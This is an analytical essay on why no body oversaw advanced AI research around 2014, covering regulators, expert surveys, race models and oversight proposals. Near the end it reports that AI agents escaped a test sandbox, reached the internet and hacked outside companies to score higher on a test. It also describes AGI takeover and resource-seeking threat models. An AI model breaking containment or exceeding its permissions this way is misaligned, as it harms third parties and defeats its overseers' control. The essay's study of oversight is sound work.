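# Long-term oversight of advanced AI: the gap in 2014 and the attempts to fill it

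## AI and its overseers in 2014

Long-term oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to govern AI systems much more capable than those already in use, starting before anyone has built them. It became a practical question around 2014. A few technology companies had begun to pursue machines with general intelligence, an aim most of the field treated as distant. No company or government had a standing body with the knowledge and power to deal with the consequences if one of these companies succeeded.

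Oversight is the power of a body outside the development team to see what the team is building, judge it, and require the team to change it or stop. An aviation authority has oversight of an aircraft maker because it can inspect a design and ground the plane. A newspaper can influence the maker by criticising the plane, but it does not have oversight because it cannot require changes.

Long-term AI risk is the risk of harm from AI systems much more capable than those of the day. It covers systems that their makers can no longer correct or switch off, and systems that give a single company or country more power than everyone else can check. It does not cover the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and high-speed trading programs came under suspicion, because the software was simple and the market recovered.

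How much good or harm an AI system could do depends a good deal on how general it is. Narrow AI works in one domain. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, so that one system could learn chess, contract law and laboratory work. MIRI (2014), a California nonprofit that studies the safety of such machines, wrote that an AGI would cope with arbitrary surroundings as Deep Blue coped with arbitrary chess positions. An AGI could also help automate scientific research, which in MIRI's view made it both uniquely valuable and uniquely hard to make safe.

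The gravest long-term risks are existential. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's early extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A large enough asteroid is an example. Long-term AI risk is a wider category because it also includes enormous harms from which humanity could recover, such as a country using AI to dominate its neighbours for a generation.

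### Who was building AI

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company with AGI as its stated goal, and agreed to an ethics board as part of the deal. Vicarious, an American company, planned to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), it had $40 million from Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the actor Ashton Kutcher. Musk told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on what was going on in AI. Outsiders in 2014 had few better ways to inspect an AI company than buying a stake in it.

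Many of the other builders signed the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Google's director of research, senior people at IBM and Microsoft, and many university professors.

AI systems in 2014 were narrow. The signatories counted speech recognition, image classification, machine translation, driverless vehicles, walking robots and question-answering among the field's successes, and called them "component tasks". Beckstead and Ord wrote that general AI existed only in "very primitive forms". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, described it as a long-term guiding idea for most of the field and a direct technical aim for only a small minority. This was awkward for anyone who wanted oversight, because no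 laboratory yet had a system that could escape human control.

### What oversight existed

Many regulators had authority over AI when it was part of a product they already regulated. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described the American ones in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 Brookings white paper. The Federal Aviation Administration handled drones, the Food and Drug Administration surgical robots, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration driverless cars. The Securities and Exchange Commission handled high-speed trading, and the Federal Communications Commission handled radios that choose their own frequency, which it had been considering for ten years.

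Calo called all this "hopelessly piecemeal" and complained mainly about a lack of expertise. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, the highway safety agency could not analyze the software itself and had to ask NASA, whose engineers cleared it in 2011. Nevada passed the first driverless-car law that same year, but its definition was so broad that it covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the legislature had to replace it.

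Each agency had authority only over particular products or markets, so better expertise would not have closed the gap for long-term risk. No agency was responsible for a research system that wasn't used for something like flying drones or treating patients. A regulator would have noticed an AGI project only once someone put the result to use, which could be too late for a system that people may be unable to correct afterwards.

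University ethics boards examined research before it started, but their job was to protect human participants, so a computer scientist whose experiment involved only software had nothing to submit. The boards also had little power over companies, even when the research involved people. In 2014 researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on Facebook users, who had no chance to opt out. Cornell's board decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. *Researching Mental Health Disorders in the Era of Social Media*, a later review of such research, quotes that decision and notes that the federal rule on human subjects does not bind private companies.

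The United Nations held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. According to *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the mandate was to discuss emerging technologies in that area, within the purposes of an existing convention on inhumane weapons. The mandate did not cover civilian AI, however powerful.

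Even on autonomous weapons, states only held talks in 2014. Boulanin and Grip report in *Humanitarian arms control* that Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and developing these weapons. Spain thought this premature, while Israel and the United States did not comment. France objected that a moratorium would hamper civilian research, because the same technology has civilian and military uses. That objection applies to almost any limit on AI development. In November the states agreed to hold another informal meeting in April 2015.

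It is harder to establish whether any government had a body for AI as such, but the writers of the time who had most reason to mention one did not. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), a reply to Calo, faulted him for leaving out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses and the coordinating work of the White House science office. These bodies funded, promoted or coordinated work on robots, but none supervised AI laboratories. Calo warned that other nations were investing more than the United States in the law and policy of new technology, but he did not name an overseer of AI anywhere.

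In Britain, Beckstead and Ord published their chapter in the evidence volume for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's 2014 report. They asked the government to add long-term AI risk to its horizon scanning, the search for problems that may be years away. The chapter came with a notice that the contributors' views were not the policy of any government.

The US Congress once had an agency for this sort of work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to give lawmakers early indications of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress withdrew its funding in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The closure saved $22 million a year and ended 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think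 Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Supporters of the cut expected other congressional agencies to fill in. Charles Bowsher, head of one of them, the General Accounting Office, said most of the high-technology reports were ones "we obviously don't have the expertise for." His agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the old office had produced in a typical year.

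The loss of the Office of Technology Assessment is easy to overrate. The office worked only for Congress, laying out options at its request and endorsing none of them. Critics found its reports too slow for the pace of lawmaking. If the office had survived, it might have given Congress a competent account of AGI research in 2014, but Congress would still have had no agency to act on it.

### What AI researchers thought

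AI researchers disagreed about whether there was anything to oversee. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, had convened a panel on the question in 2008. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported that panelists were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panelists still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

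They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but said the two cases were different. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes and had recently halted some of their own work. AI, however, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that many in the field found disappointingly slow.

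Beckstead and Ord thought the panel had done useful work but had dismissed the worry too easily. Nobody who shared it took part, and the panelists gave no reasons for their scepticism, attributing the fears largely to lay people and science fiction. About five years later, Selman, one of the panel's chairs, wrote in his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. This was his impression of his colleagues, though he was well placed to form it.

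Between November 2012 and May 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, sent a questionnaire to four groups. They avoided the term AGI, which they feared would put some people off, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They also assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

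| Group | Replies | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) | "Extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
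| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The most-cited authors' answers matter most here, because the people at an AGI conference had already chosen the subject. Their predicted dates were close to everyone else's, but they were much less pessimistic, giving the two good outcomes a combined probability of 60% on average. Beckstead and Ord reported these impact figures as a median respondent's answers, but they are means. A mean of 8% for catastrophe could come from a few very worried people among many who put it near zero.

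The survey has other weaknesses, and Müller and Bostrom were open about most of them. Seventy-one of the hundred leading authors did not reply, and sceptics may have been the most likely not to. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then sent personal emails pressing 28 non-respondents to reply, and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but were far too few to rule it out. The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". For the 90% question that was 28 people, about one respondent in six, and counting them would move the median later than 2075.

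Beckstead and Ord added that AI researchers are experts in building systems and have no special training in forecasting what society will do with them. They concluded from the panel and the survey that nobody could rule out a serious risk, so governments should investigate it. That is about as strong a conclusion as a survey of 29 questionnaires can support.

People disagreed about how advanced AI would develop as well as when. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single AI project might get far ahead of the others and then get its way worldwide. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collected the replies. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence consists of many separate skills that no single advance would improve together, so no project should be able to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal, suspected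 that growing complexity might limit machines at the same point as human minds. If Hanson was right, an overseer would have many rival projects to watch and some time to do it, whereas Bostrom's scenario might leave only one project that mattered and very little warning.

### Calls for change

Bostrom's book did more than any other work of 2014 to bring the subject to public attention. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans would be catastrophic unless its makers took great care over its goals. Brundage admired the book but found few concrete proposals in it for how society should act.

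In the Brookings paper, Calo proposed a small federal robotics commission whose engineers and lawyers would advise agencies, courts and legislators. He thought giving it enforcement powers at that stage would be "deeply inadvisable".

Musk went further in a public interview at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October. He called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and, Live Science reported, said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at the national and international level. He did not describe what that oversight would look like.

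Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, founded a programme at Stanford University that was meant to last a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) planned a standing committee with rotating members and a new report every five years, and included loss of control in a list of eighteen topics.

The open letter followed on 11 January 2015, a few days after a conference in Puerto Rico. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind among the first signatories. The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" but did not ask for a regulator. Four days later, Musk gave $10 million for such research.

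## Why neither markets nor governments supplied oversight

Two British documents from 2014 tried to explain why companies and governments were doing so little about long-term AI risk and a few similar dangers. One was *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a policy brief published in September by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute directed by Bostrom. The other was Beckstead and Ord's chapter in the Chief Scientific Adviser's report. The two documents make the same argument, in several passages almost word for word, and Beckstead, Ord and Bostrom were among the seven people who wrote the brief.

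The argument covers engineered viruses and deliberate changes to the climate as well as AI. The institute had two worries about AGI. The first country or group to develop it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a system more capable than people might do something very destructive as a step toward finishing its task. Beckstead and his co-authors attributed the lack of preparation to incentives and gave four reasons.

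### Four reasons for inaction

Protection from a global catastrophe is a global public good. It benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so markets and single countries supply too little of it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and is worth $10 billion to the world. A country with a twentieth of the world's economy gets about $500 million of that benefit, so it loses money by paying for the measure alone, and a company gets far less. The problem is worse for some threats, because a single country that refuses to cooperate can still cause the disaster.

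People also tend to notice a kind of risk only after it has happened once. The adviser's own report, *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014), mentions the disasters on the Piper Alpha oil platform, on the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and at King's Cross Underground station, which pushed Britain to examine its rules and act. No such disaster had involved AGI, and the first one might be too large to learn from. The Future of Humanity Institute added that in a market, a few speculators who think hard about an unprecedented event can move the price even if everyone else ignores it. A global public good has no such price, so governments have to agree on how much the risk matters before they can pay for anything.

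The third reason is that the costs of regulation fall on regulators and a few companies, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, and nobody sees them when the rules work. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to lobby against rules than the public has to lobby for them. Walport and Craig observed a similar problem from inside government, where ministers get "little or no recognition when adversity is averted."

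But they also described an opposite incentive. A regulator who lets something harmful through will probably be in serious trouble, while one who blocks something useful will probably suffer no consequences. That ought to produce too much caution. Both claims can be true, because the second is about regulators who are already responsible for a product, and nobody was responsible for AGI in 2014. The lobbying part of the argument is weak for AI at that date, because the institute gave no example of a company fighting rules on AGI and there were hardly any rules to fight.

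Finally, many of the people who would benefit from prevention are not born yet and cannot vote. The institute added that short election cycles give politicians little reason to deal with distant problems, a point that Beckstead and Ord left out of the chapter. The leading researchers' median estimate was that human-level AI had even odds of arriving by 2050, 36 years or nine American presidential terms later. A president who spent money and goodwill on oversight in 2014 would have left office long before anyone could tell whether it had been worth it. The point about future generations is less persuasive here than for nuclear waste, because many living voters, such as a 30-year-old who would be 66 in 2050, also had a stake in AGI.

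These reasons apply differently to companies and governments. A company gains almost nothing from making the whole world safer, so the public-good argument is almost enough to explain why companies didn't supply oversight. It is less convincing for governments, which exist partly to pay for things that markets won't. Election cycles and one-sided lobbying apply only to governments. The lack of precedent affects both, but governments more, because they often write safety rules after an accident.

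### What prevention would be worth

The Future of Humanity Institute also estimated how much the world should be willing to pay. World output was about $70 trillion a year. If output never grew, and people valued each year's output 3% less than the previous year's, all future output would be worth 70 ÷ 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion. The institute rounded this down to $2,000 trillion. It then assumed a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe over the century, which is 0.1% a year, and supposed that the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of all that value:

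$2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 = $200 billion a year

The answer moves a great deal when the inputs do.

| Change to the inputs | Value of removing the risk, per year |
|---|---|
| None | $200 billion |
| Risk of 1% over the century, not 10% | $20 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys everything, not a tenth | $2 trillion |
| Discount rate of 5%, not 3% | $140 billion |
| Output grows 2% a year | $700 billion |

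(The last two rows use unrounded figures. Without rounding, the institute's own inputs give $233 billion.)

The 10% is the least reliable input. It came from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were presumably more worried than most people, and it covers every technology, not just AI. The $200 billion is also the value of removing the risk completely, which no policy could do. But if AI made up only a hundredth of the risk, and an oversight body could remove only a hundredth of AI's share, the body would still be worth $20 million a year, twice what Musk gave to AI safety research in January 2015. The calculation therefore supports a small body even on pessimistic assumptions, but it supports an expensive one only if AI is a large part of the risk.

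The public-good argument explains only part of the shortfall. The United States produced roughly a fifth of world output, so it would have received around $40 billion of the $200 billion benefit. Even acting purely selfishly, it should therefore have spent something. The argument explains why a large country would spend too little, but not why American spending on oversight was close to nothing. The other three reasons, or plain disbelief, have to account for the rest.

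Many of the institute's proposals were cheap. It wanted governments to put these risks on their risk registers, commission an independent review like the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, and give scientists a way to report safety concerns anonymously. To address the market failure directly, it proposed requiring laboratories in dangerous fields to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, so that riskier work would cost more. It is hard to see how this would work for AGI, because insurers set prices largely from past claims, of which there were none, and could not pay out after a catastrophe big enough to ruin them. The only proposal specific to AI was a subsidy for safe virtual environments in which developers would test new systems by default.

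### Why a careful company might still cut corners

A company may have no reason to pay for other people's safety, but an AI disaster would hit the company too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a small mathematical model to explain why it might take the risk anyway. They assumed the following:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely.
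- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which they call enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

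They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take the case where everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the second by an amount Δ. Say the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So it has no reason to overtake as long as

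*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or total safety if that number is above 1.

For example, let team A have a capability of 0.9 and team B 0.6, with an enmity of 0.5. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which B can beat with safety just under 0.7. This gives B a payoff of nearly 0.7, compared with 0.5 for letting A win, so B cuts corners. To prevent this, A has to reduce its safety to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. B would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting A win, so it doesn't try. A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, A could keep a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

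In the same example, both teams would gain from an overseer with power over both of them, but A would lose from one with power over A alone. If A promised total safety on its own, B would win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall to about 30%, but A's expected payoff would drop from 0.6 to 0.35, so A has no selfish reason to make the promise. If an overseer could hold both teams to total safety, A would win with no risk of disaster, and expected payoffs would rise from 0.6 to 1 for A and from 0.3 to 0.5 for B.

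Armstrong and colleagues also derived the average chance of disaster when teams know less. Their formulas give these results when μ is 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
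| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does information about each other's progress, because a team that can see a rival close behind knows it must drop its precautions to stay ahead.

Armstrong and his co-authors thought the AI research of their day was close to the table's first column, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it. In that column, two rivals take no risks, though five bitter rivals take large ones. So the model works better as a warning about the end of a race than as an explanation of 2014, when nobody could tell who was ahead.

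The outcome also depends heavily on how bad the teams think a disaster would be. Enmity in the model is the ratio of what a team loses if a rival wins to what it loses in a disaster. If a team considers disaster a hundred times worse than defeat, its enmity is 0.01, and a lead of 0.01 is enough for total safety.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe is large enough relative to the benefit of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm is small enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears being the only one to stop. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

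*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reached a similar result for two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, they race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, even without government intervention.

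The danger may have to be very high, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. Mutual safety is stable only if being unsafe has at least about a 52% chance of ruining the unsafe developer, and it is the only stable outcome if that chance is above about 92%.

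Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 paper's. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to keep up. The results differ because each team in the 2013 model makes one choice and can't react, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. When companies can react, each has a reason not to speed up if it knows its rival will see. Real companies can react, so the newer result is probably the better guide for an overseer deciding what to make public.

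### The case for doing nothing

All of these arguments assume that AGI is dangerous. A simpler explanation for the lack of oversight is that it wasn't needed, because AGI was remote or harmless, or that nobody could do anything useful about AGI yet. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals completed in 2014, groups these views under the heading "Do nothing".

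Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker were among those who called AGI remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on unlikely futures. Daniel Dennett called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention away from more immediate threats. The American judge Richard Posner took the milder position that people should gather information now and leave dedicated efforts for later.

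Others expected AGI but did not fear it. Blay Whitby pointed out that the most intelligent people have not consistently ended up with the most authority, and saw no particular reason for machines to act against humans. Drew McDermott noted that there were no good examples of algorithms that could be improved indefinitely. Francis Heylighen argued that the combined intelligence of a society would always outmatch a single computer.

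The argument about timing is the most relevant to oversight. If AGI was decades away, later efforts would fit the technology better because people would know what it looked like. A regulator in 2014 would have had no dangerous system to inspect and might have written rules for the wrong kind of machine. Even for driverless cars, which already existed, Nevada had to replace its first law.

Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that ignoring the risk requires confidence that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, or that hardly any useful work is possible yet. They added a fourth option, which a couple of writers had defended, that it wouldn't matter if AGI destroyed humanity. Experts disagreed too much about dates for anyone to be justified in feeling confident either way. AGI could be dangerous because a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. AGIs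 might also gain a great deal of influence without being much cleverer than people, because they could copy themselves and think faster. And early research might identify whole classes of unsafe design before companies had invested heavily in them.

They compared AGI with asteroids. If one civilisation-threatening asteroid arrives every 100,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is about 0.1%, and people generally agree that this risk is worth studying. AGI within a century seemed much more likely than that. The comparison is a good argument for research but a weaker one for oversight, because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit and know what they are looking for, and neither was true of AGI.

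History gives the "too early" view some support. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked into 20 possible cases of people acting on a severe problem at least a decade ahead, with no broad scientific concern, no experience of similar problems and no feedback on whether the effort was working. None was clearly as prescient as the best case the group already knew, that of the physicist Leó Szilárd. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction, foresaw its use in explosives by 1934, and got the British War Office to accept the patent as a secret by 1936. Successful preparation this early seems to be rare, though the search took only 10 to 20 hours and six of the cases might look better on a closer reading.

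The sceptics have a strong case that scepticism caused the inaction, whether or not they were right about the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted regulation among the more promising responses, but thought it unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. Governments had also overcome the public-good problem before, when they agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987, after scientists had found a hole in it.

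The reaction to Beckstead and Ord's chapter supports the same conclusion. Walport and Craig had access to the chapter and gave it one paragraph. They told readers to be careful of the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology might threaten the human race, accepted that governments should look ahead for such risks, and remarked that humans had opened the box when they discovered fire. Neither of them had to win an election, so short election cycles explain little of this reaction. They seem to have been unpersuaded, or at least more worried about Britain missing out on useful technology.

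They also advised policymakers to discuss specific uses of a technology rather than the technology in general. This is sensible for nanoparticles or a genetically modified crop, but for AGI it leaves out the main concern, that one system could be put to almost any use.

### What later events settle

By 2026 it was hard to maintain that advanced AI posed no serious risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident closely resembles the accident the Oxford institute had described, in which an AI takes a harmful action on the way to finishing a task, though it was on a far smaller scale.

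The incident is also relevant to the claim that people act only after a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. The institute had feared that people might have no chance to learn from experience about AI risk, but smaller accidents came first and changed the minds of some important people.

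AI companies did not restrain themselves even after their leaders came to believe in the danger, so disbelief cannot be the whole explanation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved the relevant safety problems well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that he and more than 1,200 other employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is what the race model predicts for people who believe in the risk but cannot bind their rivals.

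But this evidence is about 2026, and companies may have felt no such pressure in 2014, when they had much less to gain from racing. The people reporting the pressure are also not neutral. Dario Amodei, who signed the statement, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has called for limits on the pace of the whole industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that keeps everyone in place, and it suits any competitor to believe that it can't stop unless the others do.

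Competition law is another obstacle for companies that try to agree on restraint. The work from 2013 and 2014 did not mention it, even though Armstrong and his co-authors had suggested agreements between teams and even mergers. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver.

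The argument that 2014 was too early has held up better than the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense even in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right about 2023, the point applies even more to 2014. But he was talking about slowing development, which is only one of the things an overseer can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled joining work on understanding and addressing AI's risks as early as 2016. Much of what the Oxford institute wanted, such as an independent review or a contact point for worried engineers, did not require a powerful AI system.

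## What an oversight body would have to guarantee

By 2014, several writers had proposed ways to control AGI research, despite the argument that it was too early to do so. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected these ideas in the "Regulate research" section of their survey. The more developed proposals were for review boards, a national risk board and an international treaty. Another writer wanted governments to fund safety research instead of regulating AGI research.

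### The proposals of the time

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) proposed review boards of AI experts, trained in the ethics of advanced AI, who would evaluate each research proposal and decide whether the project was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects, such as better spellchecking, could go ahead. Projects that might lead to AGI would face restrictions, ranging from supervision or a funding limit to a complete ban.

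The proposal was modelled on the boards that review medical research, which had regulated experiments since the 1970s despite "limited formal enforcement power". The proposal also cited the Asilomar guidelines of 1975, which prohibited some dangerous experiments. Biologists had largely obeyed them, even though a scientist could have gained an edge by breaking them. These examples are encouraging for universities but less so for a company like DeepMind, because the existing boards had little power over companies.

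A board would also have to sort every project into one of two groups, and a program that taught itself dozens of video games could reasonably go in either. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2019) proposes a less rigid version, based mainly on the committees that oversee biological hazards, in which the level of review rises with the project's risk.

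Richard Posner thought that dedicated work on AGI could wait, but he still wanted a general safeguard against dangerous research. He proposed a law requiring projects in dangerous fields to go before a federal catastrophic-risk board, which would forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. The proposal comes from his book on many kinds of catastrophe. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, lists asteroid impacts among the four risks the book examines. Posner also disagreed with Yampolskiy and Fox about who should judge. In his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he argues that society cannot leave protective measures to scientists, and that law and the social sciences are crucial to them.

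Posner's board would have had the force of law, but only in the United States. A weaker body was still only a draft proposal in 2022, when LawAI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* offered text for a presidential order. Under that order, the White House office that reviews regulations would convene a working group on catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, Wilson (2013) proposed a treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society would decide whether the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology was unacceptably risky. If so, every member state would have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until researchers knew more. Developers who wanted to continue would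 have to rebut the concern. The experts would therefore not need to prove that a project was dangerous, which matters when the kind of accident they are trying to prevent has not yet happened.

Wilson's proposal was unusually detailed. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register, give notice of certain activities and open their records to international inspectors. The experts could demand permits, set safety rules and punish violations even when they had harmed no one. Member states could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. They could also change the treaty by vote, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits.

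It was less clear where such a body would sit. Wilson considered the United Nations and the World Health Organization, which had produced only one treaty, on tobacco. In an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Wilson and Seth Baum noted that AI seems to fall outside the mandate of the UN's environment programme. They suggested that a new international body may be the best option.

In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) rejected regulation. McGinnis thought computing was so central to military power that limits on AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth", and doubted that any state could stop individuals from doing the research. The paper argued that the United States should instead fund work on "friendly AI", meaning AI that does not endanger people. Friendly AI might then help prevent less friendly kinds and assess the dangers of other new technologies.

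McGinnis believed people feared uncontrollable machines because they wrongly expected machines to share human malevolence. This does not answer Yampolskiy and Fox, who worried that a machine with no ill will could use up resources people need to live. McGinnis's point about hostile nations is stronger, at least as an objection to one country regulating alone.

But funding safety research is not oversight, because a company with its own money can carry on when a government refuses it a grant. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a fund that would back several teams working on safe AGI and drop any that made too little progress, but a dropped team with other money could also carry on. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes a more recent case for leaving companies alone, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce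 the laws they already have and encourage voluntary standards.

### Obstacles to regulation

Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulation because they thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not know what form regulation should take, and the difficulties they collected help explain why.

Lawmakers have to define what a law covers, but AGI had no agreed definition. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author argued that there was no clear line between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed. They thought a speculative risk was unlikely to persuade governments to restrict something so vaguely defined and so profitable.

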